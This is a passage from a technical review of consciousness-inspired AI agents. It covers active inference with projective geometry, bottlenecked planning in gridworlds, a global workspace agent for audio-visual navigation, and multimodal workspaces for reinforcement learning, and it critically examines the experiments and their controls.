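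Work on active inference without any projective space supports this explanation. Koudahl and colleagues proved that, in models with linear dynamics, fixed Gaussian noise and actions that simply add to the state, no action changes the expected information. The Euclidean agent is in much the same position. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, changed only the noise in such a model, letting the sensor's error depend on the agent's position. In his simplest example, the noise variance is 1 if the agent stays at its starting point and 5 if it moves 2 units away. The expected information is 0.55 nats for staying and 0.17 for moving, so the agent now has a reason to prefer staying based on information alone.

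Corva also ran two agents, differing only in their noise models, in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm. Both set off towards the arm they initially favoured, which held a cue they could read only from nearby. The agent with position-dependent noise read the cue, learned that the reward was in the other arm and crossed over, while the agent with fixed noise stayed. When Corva moved the cue off the route, its pull was 1.72 nats, compared with 4.49 for the goal, and the agent still moved towards the goal first. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues gave their agents no goals, so their results do not show whether projective curiosity would be strong enough to redirect a robot that also has to reach its charging dock.

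Many real sensors do sharpen nearby. A stereo camera finds depth from the difference between the images in its two lenses, known as the disparity, and *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) derives the resulting depth error as

depth error = z² × disparity error / (focal length × distance between the lenses)

The disparity error is usually roughly constant, at around 0.1 pixels. With a focal length of 500 pixels and lenses 10 centimetres apart, the depth error is 2 millimetres at 1 metre and 5 centimetres at 5 metres. *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026) also gives a depth error that grows with the square of distance for ordinary pinhole cameras. The projective agent's internal depth, z/(γz + 1), equals a constant minus a multiple of 1/(z + 1/γ). A fixed internal error therefore corresponds to the depth error of a stereo camera 1/γ behind the agent, or 10 units in the example.

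A robot with a stereo camera would thus often benefit from behaving like the projective agent, but its designer can get the same behaviour by accounting for the camera's known errors in an ordinary map. Robotics researchers were already planning this way a decade earlier. In *Information Acquisition with Sensing Robots*, Atanasov, Le Ny and colleagues (2013) used mutual information to choose a robot's path and modelled sensor noise as dependent on the robot's position. They planned many steps ahead, whereas Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues plan only one.

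The choice of objective matters too. Suppose the Euclidean agent with the distance-dependent sensor sought the most unpredictable observations instead of the most informative ones. In the example, the variance it expects in its next observation is 1.3 at a distance of 5 and 3.4 at 15, so it would back away from the object. With the same objective, the projective agent would approach, because its observations spread out more in internal units when it is close. This kind of curiosity therefore does depend on the coordinates. Nedergaard (2025), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, argues that curiosity rewards should ideally depend on the agent's information about its environment and not on how it represents that information. By this standard, a reward for unpredictable observations is badly designed.

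A better defence of the model is that the fixed error may belong to the internal space itself. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe ε partly as the error the agent tolerates in measuring the object's position. If an agent had accurate senses but could distinguish only a limited number of positions internally, a projective layout would use most of them for nearby things, and the agent could represent an object in more detail by approaching it. Perspective would then be a way to allocate limited precision, but a Euclidean map with finer cells near the agent would also do this, and the 2025 experiment does not include such a map. Testing the idea would take an agent with accurate sensors and a coarse internal store, run with each layout and the same number of distinguishable positions, and scored on how close its final estimate comes to the object.

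## Planning through an attention bottleneck

The projective agents had no bottleneck, since every object they represented could affect every choice of move. *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) comes much closer to testing the bottleneck on its own. Its simulated agent imagines the results of its actions before it moves, and at each imagined step it can attend to only a few parts of the scene. The paper compares this agent with a very similar planner that attends to everything. The two did equally well in familiar worlds, but the planner with the bottleneck did better in unfamiliar ones.

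Yoshua Bengio was one of the senior researchers on the project, and the design puts his consciousness prior into an agent that acts. "Conscious" has much the same narrow meaning here as in his paper on the prior, close to access consciousness.

### Learning a model and planning with it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to obtain more reward. A model-free agent learns a value for each action in each situation, an estimate of the reward that will eventually follow. It usually takes the action with the highest value, without predicting what the action will do. A model-based agent also learns to predict the next state, the immediate reward and whether the episode will end. Shanahan's robot could make predictions too, but his training script supplied them, whereas a model-based agent learns them from its own experience.

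An agent can use such a model in the background, as in a method called Dyna, where the model generates imaginary experience to further train the value estimates and the agent then acts without looking ahead. It can also plan at decision time by simulating several actions from its current position before it moves. Zhao and colleagues chose decision-time planning because it looks ahead from the agent's actual situation, even if that situation is new. It also limits the damage from a bad model, since the value estimates learn only from real experience.

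### How the agent chooses a move

The agent lives on a grid of 8 × 8 cells, where it has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. It can turn left, turn right or step forward. To choose a move, it does the following:

1. It encodes the scene as a set of 64 objects, one for each cell. Each object is a list of numbers, some for what the cell contains and some for its position.
2. It picks an action to simulate and scores the cells for their relevance to that action. It keeps only the highest scores (eight in the main version), sets the rest to zero and rescales those it kept.
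3. It predicts how the selected cells will change under the action, what the reward will be and whether the episode will end.
4. It writes the predicted changes back into the full set of 64 cells, which gives it an imagined next state.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 from the states it has imagined, building a tree of possible futures, until it has simulated five actions. It then makes the first move of the most promising path.

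Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explains why the fourth step can't bypass the bottleneck. The component that writes the changes back can't compute how the 64 cells affect one another, so any meaningful change has to come from the selected cells. The position numbers stay fixed during prediction, so the training procedure can compare each predicted cell with the same cell in the real next state.

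Selection also reduces computation. Relating all 64 cells to one another involves 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, while relating them to only eight selected cells involves 64 × 8 = 512.

The researchers first tried an all-or-nothing selection of cells, which failed because learning which cells mattered and learning how the world worked each depended on the other. Graded weights on the selected cells solved this by letting training adjust the selection and the predictions together.

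### One move worked by hand

Suppose the agent stands in row 4, column 1, facing right, with the goal at the far right of the grid. Lava is directly ahead, and the cells above the agent and the lava are empty. The agent has never seen this layout, and its value estimates are slightly wrong: 0.88 for stepping forward, 0.85 for turning left and 0.80 for turning right. (All the values in this example are invented.) A model-free agent with these estimates would walk into the lava.

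To simulate stepping forward, the planning agent selects its own cell and the lava cell. Its model predicts that the episode will end with no reward, so this path is worth 0. To simulate a left turn, it needs only its own cell, where the agent will now face up. The other slots in the bottleneck hold irrelevant cells. If it then simulates a step forward, its old cell becomes empty and the cell above contains the agent, while the other 62 cells stay the same.

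Suppose its five simulations cover the paths below, and it discounts future value by 1 per cent for each step:

| Simulated path | Cells that change in the last step | Value estimated at the end | Value after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2 | 0 (lava) | 0 |
| Left | 1 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Right | 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Left, forward | 2 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Left, forward, right | 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

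The best path starts with a left turn, so the agent turns left and then plans again from its new state.

The prediction that saved the agent involved two cells and would be the same anywhere on the grid, whatever the other 62 contained. A model that takes in all 64 cells could learn the same rule, but it could also pick up accidental patterns from its training worlds and fail when those patterns change. This is the argument for expecting a bottleneck to help in new situations.

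### Familiar and unfamiliar worlds

In training, the agent started on the left or right edge and the goal was on the opposite edge. A difficulty setting, fixed at 0.35, controlled how likely each cell in between was to hold lava. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. Every episode had a new random layout so that the agent could not simply memorise a route.

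For the tests, the researchers stopped the agents' learning and turned the layouts on their side, so the agents had to travel between the top and bottom edges for the first time. They tested difficulties of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. Researchers call such tasks out-of-distribution. Much of the work took place at Mila, a Montreal institute, whose summary, also titled *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compares these tasks to planning routes in a new city with skills learned at home.

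Zhao and colleagues trained each kind of agent for 2.5 million steps with 20 different seeds. Their planner is called CP, for "conscious planning". The comparison agents share as much of its design as possible:

| Agent | How it differs from CP | Familiar worlds | Unfamiliar worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP ("unconscious planning") | Its model uses all 64 cells | No significant difference | Worse than CP |
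| Model-free | It has no model and does not plan | No significant difference | Worse than CP |
| Dyna | It uses a learned model only for extra practice | Poor | Worse than CP |
| Dyna* | It gets the same extra practice from the true rules of the world | Fairly good | No significant gain over model-free |
| WM ("world model") | It learns its model from a million random steps, then freezes it | Slower and worse | Worse than CP, even with a million extra steps |
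| NOSET | It has no bottleneck, and one long list of numbers replaces the set of objects | Very poor | Worse than CP |

The paper plots success rates as curves, without a table of final scores. CP, UP and the model-free agent all came close to the best possible success rate in familiar worlds but did much worse in unfamiliar ones. At difficulty 0.35, the success-rate axis of the graph comparing these agents ends at about 60 per cent, so even CP failed in a large share of worlds that differed from its training worlds mainly in orientation.

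Planning accounts for some of CP's advantage. With planning switched off during the tests, CP and UP still did better than the model-free agent, so training with a model had improved their value estimates. But in familiar worlds, the model-free agent chose the best action more often than the planners did. Planning helped mainly where the learned values were unreliable.

Best-first tree search uses the value estimates to decide which branch to simulate next. In unfamiliar worlds, choosing branches at random worked significantly better, probably because the estimates were wrong there and misdirected the search.

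### Whether the bottleneck made the difference

Comparing CP with UP isolates the effect of the bottleneck, because both agents encode the scene as objects, learn a model, plan at decision time and estimate values in the same way. CP clearly outperformed UP in unfamiliar worlds at every difficulty. Since UP also plans and represents the scene as objects, those features cannot explain CP's lead.

The results for different bottleneck sizes suggest that the limit itself helps. Of the sizes tested, four and eight did best, ahead of two and sixteen, and all of them beat UP, which in effect has a bottleneck of 64.

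There is also some evidence of how the bottleneck helps. Zhao's thesis measures the model's errors separately for cells that were relevant to a move and cells that were not. CP's errors on the irrelevant cells fell very quickly, which left the rest of training for the relevant ones. With four or more slots, CP selected nearly all the relevant cells from early in training. As grids grew from 6 × 6 to 10 × 10, CP's performance also declined more slowly than UP's.

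CP also differs from UP in having an additional training signal, which rewards it for inferring its action from the cells selected before and after a move. The thesis introduces this signal to keep CP stable and reports that it improves results in unfamiliar worlds, especially with a small bottleneck. The four training signals listed for UP do not include it, so it could explain some of the gap. A cleaner comparison would give UP an equivalent signal.

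The gridworld also suits the bottleneck unusually well, because the agent receives each cell as a separate object and no action changes more than two cells. A warehouse robot would first have to find the objects in its camera image, and a collapsing shelf can move dozens of them at once. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only gridworlds and that the design may need careful tuning for new kinds of environment.

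### Selection without broadcast

CP sends its selected cells only to the components that predict changes, reward and the end of the episode. The value estimator receives all 64 cells, and nothing goes back to the observation encoder. Of the four workspace properties listed by Butlin and colleagues, CP clearly has limited capacity with selective attention, but it lacks global broadcast. It also makes a new selection at every simulated step, so the bottleneck does not hold information over time.

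Zhao's reason for leaving the value estimator outside the bottleneck is a problem for the workspace idea. The agent needs only one or two cells to predict the next step, but to judge how good its position is, it has to account for lava that it may not meet for another six moves. A single small store serving both purposes would have to hold both kinds of information or alternate between them. Because the value estimator is outside the bottleneck, the CP experiments support Bengio's claim about attending to a few variables but give no evidence about broadcast. To test broadcast, researchers would have to send the same selected cells to every component and compare that agent with the CP agent.

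### Planning over whole routes

Five simulated steps cover little of a large maze. *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Alver and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to whole routes with an agent called Skipper. Skipper generates 32 places it might reach, called checkpoints, and keeps 12 that are well spread out. It estimates the distance and reward between each pair and finds the best route through the resulting graph. It then heads for the first checkpoint and plans again on arrival or after eight steps, whichever comes first. While travelling, it attends to only four patches of the maze.

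Skipper was trained on 12 × 12 mazes at difficulty 0.4 and tested on new mazes at difficulties from 0.25 to 0.55, again with 20 seeds. After training on 25, 50 or 100 fixed mazes, it did significantly better at every test difficulty than a model-free agent and two existing planners that also generate their own subgoals, LEAP and Director.

When every training episode had a new maze, Skipper still did better than LEAP and Director in nearly every comparison, but it lost most of its lead over the model-free agent. The basic version of Skipper was no better than the model-free agent at any difficulty, and a version that redraws its graph whenever it replans was reliably better only at the hardest. The smaller lead supports the argument that a well-chosen structure mainly saves training data, though Zhao and colleagues point out that endless new mazes are rarely practical outside a simulation.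 But CP also had a new world in every training episode and still beat its model-free rival, so the two studies' results differ on whether varied practice can replace the structure.

Skipper is weaker evidence for the bottleneck than CP is. To test the effect of attention, the researchers replaced it with an ordinary network that received the whole maze as one long list. The version with attention learned faster and did better in new mazes, but the replacement also lost the division into patches, which lets an agent apply what it learns in one place to another. The patches are also so large, at 8 × 8 cells each, that four could in principle cover all 144 cells of the maze.

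Skipper also showed a danger of planning with imagined states. In one run, it imagined a checkpoint that did not exist and estimated that this checkpoint was very close to everywhere else. It then calculated that it could reach the goal through it in 2.2 steps, when the goal was at least 17 steps away. The researchers reduced the problem by training the distance estimates on imagined checkpoints as well as real ones, which raised the estimated distance to unreachable places. After this, Skipper almost never chose a nonexistent target during training.

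*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) turns this remedy into a separate component that rejects targets it estimates the agent can't reach. The component needs suitable training of its own, or it will accept the same impossible targets. Zhao's thesis reports that it significantly improved several kinds of planning agent. Attention alone would not provide this check, because a place that does not exist can still seem highly relevant to a plan.

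### From gridworlds to camera images

Later planners work with images, in which objects are not already separated. *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning* (2025) describes a planner that divides a camera image into patches and leaves some of them out when it imagines the future. The experiments cover eight simulated environments and two tasks on a real robot arm, such as putting a block in a cup. They also compare planners that use different amounts of information, including one that uses every patch and one that reduces the whole image to a single summary, much as Zhao and colleagues compared bottleneck sizes. Training the model to handle missing patches improved planning across a range of omission rates. But the main aim is to save computation, whereas CP was meant to cope better with unfamiliar worlds.

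*GOLeWM* (2026) describes a model that represents a scene as a set of object slots and learns to predict how they change. Over three training runs, each scored on six sets of 50 attempts, planning with these slots succeeded in about 96 per cent of attempts at pushing a T-shaped block into place, 92 per cent at moving a cube and 84 per cent at reaching a target with a jointed arm. Planning over learned objects therefore works well outside gridworlds. These success rates do not measure the effect of attending to only a few objects at a time, which would require running the same model with a limit on how many slots it can use at each step.

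## A workspace agent finding sound sources in 3D buildings

The planner that Zhao and colleagues built selects a few parts of a scene to plan with, but it never sends the selection back to its senses. *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, a 2024 paper by Rousslan Dossa, Kai Arulkumaran and three colleagues, describes an agent that both selects and broadcasts. It is meant to have all four workspace properties listed by Butlin and colleagues. In tests in scans of real buildings, the agent had to walk to an object it had heard, and it succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts. A control agent without the workspace did worse when both had a small memory and about as well when both had a large one.

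### Walking to a sound that stops

The simulator comes from *SoundSpaces* (2019). It uses 3D scans of real buildings and calculates what an agent would hear in each ear at each spot. In its first task, the target was a phone that never stopped ringing, so the agent could follow the sound all the way to it.

Chen, Al-Halah and Grauman (2020), in *Semantic Audio-Visual Navigation*, made the task harder. The target is one of 21 kinds of object, such as a sink, a toilet or a chair, and its sound lasts 15 seconds on average. The agent is not told what or where the object is. It moves between points 1 metre apart and can go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. It succeeds only if it stops within 1 metre of the object that made the sound, so stopping beside another object of the same kind is a failure.

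In this version, each step comes with one second of sound. *Semantic Audio-Visual Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent that knows the way needs an average of 26.5 actions in the test episodes. A typical sound therefore stops a little over halfway along even a perfect route. After that, the agent has to rely on what it remembers and sees. If it heard dripping, for example, it could look for a kitchen or bathroom and then for a sink. Dossa and colleagues chose the task because it seemed to need working memory.

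### One step of the agent

Suppose the sink is dripping somewhere to the left and the camera shows a hallway. The agent carries over its workspace from the previous step, a list of numbers called w₍ₜ₋₁₎, and does the following:

1. One network processes the camera image, and another processes the spectrograms, which show the frequencies reaching each ear over time.
2. Each sense has its own recurrent unit, a small network with a memory. The unit combines the new input, its own previous state and w₍ₜ₋₁₎ to produce the current features, vₜ for vision and aₜ for sound. Feeding w₍ₜ₋₁₎ into both senses is the broadcast.
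3. An attention mechanism computes three mixtures, one each on behalf of vision, sound and the old workspace. Each mixture can draw on four sources: vₜ, aₜ, w₍ₜ₋₁₎ and a null option, which stands for attending to nothing.
4. A central recurrent unit takes the third mixture as its memory and the other two as its input. Its output is the new workspace, wₜ.
5. A last network turns wₜ into a probability for each of the four actions.

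The weights in a mixture always add up to 1, so without a null option the agent would have to spread all its attention over real signals even when none of them mattered. Suppose, using invented scores, that the mixture for sound gives vision a score of 2, sound 1, and the old workspace and the null option 0 each. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the score, so vision gets 61 per cent, sound 22 per cent, and the other two 8 per cent each. If the null option scored 5 instead, it would get 93 per cent, leaving 7 per cent for the other three.

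This workspace differs from the one Baars described. Its capacity is the length of a list of numbers, from 32 to 512, rather than a count of items. Its attention mechanism also blends the senses instead of selecting one.

Dossa and colleagues also had to limit how the broadcast was trained, because training was otherwise unstable. Training passes error signals backwards through the network, and they blocked these signals from passing from the sensory units into the previous workspace. The sensory units could still learn to use the broadcast, but the workspace could not learn through that route what would be useful to send. This may have made the broadcast less useful than it could have been.

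### The control agent and the training

The control agent has the same two senses, each with its own recurrent unit, and the same central recurrent unit. It has no attention mechanism, and its central memory does not feed back into the senses. It is the original *SoundSpaces* agent with a memory added to each sense.

Both agents learned by behaviour cloning, which means copying an expert. The expert was a program in the simulator that has access to the target's location, and it supplied 500,000 recorded steps. At each step, the main training penalty is

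−ln(probability the agent gave to the expert's action)

The penalty is 0.36 if the agent gives the expert's action a probability of 0.7, and 2.30 if it gives a probability of 0.1. Each training run had 50,000 rounds of 1,500 steps, so each recorded step came up about 150 times on average.

Cloning gives the two agents identical experience. In reinforcement learning, an agent's own choices determine what it sees next, and that alone can lead two designs to very different results. But an expert that knows where to go never has to search, so its recordings contain few examples of how to recover after losing the target.

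Dossa and colleagues also tested workspaces of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers, each against a control agent with a central memory of the same size. They tuned every version with ten trial runs and trained it with five random seeds. The final runs alone took more than 8,616 hours on graphics processors.

### A lead at small sizes

The workspace agent succeeded in about 80 per cent of episodes at every size except 256, where some runs did badly. Dossa and colleagues think those runs were outliers. The control agent succeeded in only a little over 60 per cent of episodes during training, and its results varied more. It became competitive only at the larger sizes.

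Each run's score is its success rate over its latest 50 test episodes. If the true rate is 80 per cent, this score has a standard error of nearly 6 points. A gap approaching 20 points across several runs is unlikely to be due to the chance selection of episodes, but smaller differences between sizes mean little.

The tuning is a more serious worry. Dossa and colleagues tuned three settings separately for each agent at each size. One was the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change after each round. Their tuned values, in thousandths, were:

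| Size of workspace or central memory | Control agent | Workspace agent |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 128 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 256 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

At the three smallest sizes, the control agent's learning rate was 1.5 to 10 times the workspace agent's. Its rate was much lower at 512, one of the sizes where it caught up. The workspace agent's learning rate was highest at 256, the only size where that agent faltered. High learning rates often make training unstable, so they could explain at least some of the control agent's weakness.

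The tuning runs also stopped at 25,000 rounds, halfway through a full run, so a learning rate that looked best at that point could have caused trouble later. Dossa and colleagues noticed that performance sometimes fell after the halfway mark and suspected this was the reason. Five pairs of numbers are too few to settle the matter, and the control agent may simply be harder to train, which would be a practical advantage for the workspace. Running both agents at several shared learning rates would help separate these explanations.

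### Why 25 per cent is the wrong comparison

Dossa and colleagues mention that the original agent for this task, trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded about 25 per cent of the time. The workspace agent succeeded more than three times as often, but the difference may not be due to the workspace.

The two figures come from different tests. Chen and colleagues trained their agent by trial and error for 300 million steps, then tested it for 1,000 episodes in buildings it had never entered. It succeeded in 24.8 per cent of episodes when the sounds were also new to it and in 33.9 per cent when it had heard them in training. Dossa and colleagues report no separate test in new buildings. Their agent also learned from an expert that always made the right move.

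Some differences favoured the older agent, which received depth images and its own position, while the workspace agent had only colour images and sound. The older agent also estimated the target's location from sound. Chen and colleagues used the true location only in training, to teach the component that makes this estimate, though Dossa and colleagues write that the agent relied on the target's location.

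The control agent's results show how much the conditions matter. Chen and colleagues also tested the original *SoundSpaces* agent, which is similar to the control agent, and it succeeded in 18.0 per cent of episodes with new sounds and 21.6 per cent with familiar ones. The control agent, which adds a memory to each sense, succeeded in over 60 per cent of episodes under behaviour cloning. Most of the difference between 25 and 80 per cent is therefore unrelated to the workspace.

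### What the trained agents do with their senses

To find out what information the agents held, Dossa and colleagues trained small separate networks, called probes, on the agents' internal numbers. One kind of probe was trained to name the target's category and another to identify the scene. If a probe does much better than chance, the internal numbers contain that information, although the agent may not use it.

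The results favoured the workspace only slightly. Probes could usually read the target's category from the sound features and, less reliably, from vision, where accuracy ranged from 14 to 37 per cent against about 5 per cent by chance. At sizes up to 128 numbers, the workspace agent's central memory held somewhat more information about the target on average than the control agent's. Larger memories held more information in the control agent, but there was no trend with size in the workspace agent. None of this was obviously related to success.

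When the sound stopped, the probes' accuracy dropped abruptly for both agents. This counts against the idea that a workspace keeps important information available over time, as Dossa and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that in some episodes the agent was already close enough to finish by sight.

Alternatively, the agents may have forgotten what the object was but remembered roughly where it was. Dossa and colleagues probed for the category and the scene, not for the target's direction or distance. Location was more useful than category to the agent of Chen and colleagues, which succeeded in 23.9 per cent of episodes with only an estimate of the target's location, 20.5 per cent with only an estimate of its category, and 24.8 per cent with both.

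In agents with small workspaces, attention was mixed and shifted between vision and sound during a walk. As the workspace grew, the attention weights moved towards all or nothing and changed less, and in the largest agents they settled almost at the start of the episode. Dossa and colleagues conclude that a small workspace forces an agent to attend flexibly and that a large one removes that pressure.

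This is some of the clearest evidence that workspace capacity affects how an embodied agent attends, but it doesn't show that flexible attention helps. Agents with shifting attention found the target about as often as agents with fixed attention, and the attention patterns differed between seeds.

On average, the mixtures for sound and vision each drew mostly on the other sense. The null option and the previous workspace got little weight. The central unit uses the third mixture as its record of the past, but that mixture contained little of the previous workspace. Information about the past therefore had to be kept mainly in the sensory units, either through the broadcast or through those units' own memories.

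Dossa and colleagues conclude that the agents use the broadcast to carry information through time. They compared the sizes of the weights that each sensory unit applies to the previous workspace and to the current input, adjusting for the size of the signals. The weights on the previous workspace were larger for both senses.

The comparison leaves out each unit's third input, its own previous state, which could carry the same information. Large weights are also weak evidence that an agent uses a signal, because a signal that hardly changes from step to step has little effect on behaviour however large its weights. A trained agent can also make little use of its broadcast, as the model in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* did. Dossa and colleagues could have cut the broadcast in the trained agents and counted how many more targets they missed, but they report no such test.

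### Two changes at once

The control agent lacked both the attention mechanism and the broadcast, so the workspace agent's lead cannot be attributed to either one alone. Attention might have produced all of it, by letting sound guide the use of vision before anything reached the central memory. Two more agents would help separate the effects, one with attention but no broadcast and one with broadcast but no attention. Each would need training from scratch at the small sizes, where the lead appeared.

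The broadcast could also help for a reason that has little to do with global workspace theory. A small workspace can store little about the past, but each sensory unit has its own memory, which the workspace can use as extra storage by broadcasting its contents to the units. The control agent has the same sensory memories but cannot copy its central memory into them. This would explain, without any role for selection, why the workspace agent's lead disappears as the central memory grows.

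The workspace agent also has more connections than a control agent with a central memory of the same size, because attention and broadcast both need weights. Giving the control agent a slightly larger central memory might make the comparison fairer. It could also narrow the gap, since the control agent improved with size.

### Why the benefit was small

The workspace agent did about as well with a working memory of 32 numbers as with one of 512. Dossa and colleagues infer that the task needs very little short-term memory and call it inadequate for testing working memory capacity. They suspect that a richer environment would bring out larger benefits, and cite Mugan and MacIver's argument that the greater complexity of land habitats favoured the evolution of planning.

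They also consider two less welcome explanations. A workspace may have given animals only a trivial advantage, or the list of indicator properties may be too vague to capture what makes a biological workspace useful. They think the second is more likely, because workspace-like activity has persisted through evolution even though the cortex uses a lot of energy.

That reasoning supports a benefit in brains, which have many specialised networks to coordinate, but this agent has only two senses. The argument from wiring doesn't apply to it, since two senses can exchange information through two one-way links, while a hub needs four. Attention also has little to select, because each episode has only one sound. So an agent could have all four properties, or meet a more detailed list of them, and still gain little because it has few specialists.

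Zeng and colleagues' version of the task helps check whether the original demanded too little memory. The agent moves in steps of 25 centimetres and turns by 15 degrees, and the target starts to sound up to five seconds into the episode. Even an agent that knows the way needs about 78 actions. An agent that received the target's true category and position only while the target was sounding succeeded in 41.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 75.0 per cent for one that went on receiving them afterwards. Keeping track of a silent target can therefore raise success by more than 30 percentage points, which makes this a much better test of memory than a task for which 32 numbers are enough.

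The best learning agent in that study, MAGNet, succeeded in 37.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 25.6 per cent for the agent of Chen and colleagues after retraining. MAGNet stores up to 150 past observations and a separate record of up to 128 steps of evidence about the target, and it can attend to any of them without a narrow workspace. When Zeng and colleagues removed the target record, its success rate fell to 33.9 per cent. A large memory helped on this task, and nobody has shown that a small shared memory would do as well.

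In the same study, Zeng and colleagues ran a test better suited to a workspace. They added a second sound from another object and told the agents which category to look for. MAGNet's success rate fell to 19.3 per cent, barely above the older agent's 18.5, and it went to the wrong sound in 7.8 per cent of episodes. The agent that always had the target's true position still succeeded in 74.3 per cent. Selection in a workspace should let an agent pick one of two sounds and keep following it, but Dossa and colleagues' agent has not been tested on this task.

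Later work has used the theory more than the experiment. Nakanishi and colleagues, for instance, cite the agent but do not test it further. Testing the two missing control agents is still the most direct way to find out what produced the lead at small sizes. Testing a version with noisy sensors would show whether the broadcast also spreads one sense's errors to the other.

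## Imagined experience in a shared multimodal representation

The sound-finding agent learned by copying an expert and never simulated the results of its own actions. Rufin VanRullen's group at the CerCo laboratory in Toulouse has built a workspace agent that learns what to do from imagined episodes. In a simple test world, it needed about 20,000 real steps to perform as well as a well-known agent of the same general kind did after about 200,000. But the workspace had already been trained a lot before those steps, and its inputs don't compete to enter it.

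VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed the design in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020). They suggested linking several networks, each already trained on one kind of input, through one shared latent space, the global latent workspace. A latent space is a layer of a network that encodes the key elements of an input, usually as a short list of numbers. In their plan, a network's output enters the workspace when attention selects it, either because the input is striking or because the task calls for it.

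### One scene as a picture and as a list

In *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023) built a version of a global workspace with two modules, one for images and one for descriptions. They left out attention, reasoning that two modules do not need to compete.

Suppose the scene is a small red egg on a black background, left of centre and turned by a quarter-circle. As a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, it takes 3,072 numbers. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, reduces these to 12. As a list of attributes, the scene takes 11 numbers:

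- shape: 1, 0, 0 (egg, not triangle or diamond)
- position: −0.5, 0
- size: −0.8
- angle: 0, 1 (its cosine and sine)
- colour: 1, −1, −1 (red, green, blue)

Each module has an encoder, which turns its numbers into a workspace code, and a decoder, which turns a workspace code back into the module's own format. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to reduce four penalties, or losses:

1. Alignment. The picture and the list should produce nearly the same code, and different scenes should produce different ones.
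2. Translation. If the picture goes in and the list decoder reads the code, the result should be the 11 numbers above. The same applies from list to picture.
3. Half cycle. If the picture goes in and the picture decoder reads the code, the original picture should come back.
4. Full cycle. The picture becomes a code, then a list, then a code again, then a picture, which should match the original.

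The total loss is a weighted sum of the four losses. The first two need matched pairs, meaning a picture and a list describing the same scene, while the cycles need only one or the other. Cycles alone are not enough, because a network that always described red pictures as green, and drew red pictures from green descriptions, would complete every full cycle perfectly. A few matched pairs rule this out. With the cycle losses and 5,000 matched pairs, the system of Devillers and colleagues translated and aligned about as well as one trained on 30,000 pairs without the cycle losses.

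They count a system as a workspace if it aligns the two codes and also trains decoders to read them. By this definition CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, has no workspace, because it aligns its codes without training decoders. The definition is looser than Baars's, since their system has no separate store that modules write to, only two sets of codes trained to match.

### A policy that changes senses

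If a picture and a list of the same scene have the same code, an agent that has learned what to do from lists should also know what to do from pictures. In *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*, Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024) tested this in two simulated worlds. They trained the workspace, froze it, and trained a policy (the network that chooses actions) on codes from one sense. They then switched the policy to the other sense with no further training.

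In the Factory world, a wheeled robot has to find and reach a table. It receives either camera images or a list of seven values for its own position and heading and the table's position, heading and colour. In Simple Shapes, the agent moves a shape, such as the red egg, one pixel or turns it 5.6 degrees at a time until the shape is in the centre and points upwards.

The researchers compared the full workspace with three alternatives: a version without the two cycle losses, a version with only alignment, which resembled CLIP, and AVAE, an earlier method that links two VAEs. They trained each on all the pairs (200,000 for Factory and 500,000 for Simple Shapes) and again on a quarter or a hundredth of them. They averaged each result over five training runs of the policy.

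Policies that used the full workspace transferred almost perfectly in both directions, in both worlds and with both amounts of data. AVAE policies did so only in Simple Shapes with all the pairs, and the other two never did. The pattern was the same in Simple Shapes with a second learning algorithm.

The workspace also helped an agent that had only one sense throughout. In Factory, a robot facing away from the table cannot see it, and a policy trained directly on images did worse than one trained on the list. A policy trained on workspace codes of images closed most of that gap when the workspace was trained on all the pairs. The matched lists had probably taught the image encoder to work out where the robot and table were. This could help robot builders, since exact positions are often available in a simulator but not once the robot is in use.

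Maytié and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to "broadcast", because the version with alignment alone did badly even without a switch of sense. Training the decoders seems to force the codes to keep details that alignment would discard. But the agent doesn't use the decoders while it acts, because its policy reads the code directly and nothing returns to the picture or list modules. The comparison therefore tests a way of training codes, whereas the sound-finding agent fed its workspace back into its senses at every step.

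A simpler control would have been a network that translates pictures into lists, followed by a policy trained on lists. This pipeline has no representation shared between the senses, but its policy should also transfer from lists to pictures wherever the translation is accurate. The experiments did not include this control, so they show that the cycle losses improve transfer but not that transfer needs a shared space.

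### Practising in imagination

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a world model as an internal model of how the world changes over time and how actions affect it. Zhao and colleagues' bottlenecked planner used one to choose its next move, whereas Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, trains its policy on episodes that its world model generates.

Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025), in *Multimodal Dreaming*, put the world model inside the workspace. Their agent, GW-Dreamer, learns the Simple Shapes task in a repeating cycle:

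1. It takes some real steps and stores what happened. At each step it receives both the picture and the list.
2. The frozen workspace combines the two codes into one, z, which has 10 numbers: z = tanh(½ × picture code + ½ × list code). The function tanh keeps each number between −1 and 1.
3. The world model, a recurrent network, learns from the stored steps. Given z and an action, it predicts the next z, the reward and whether the episode ends.
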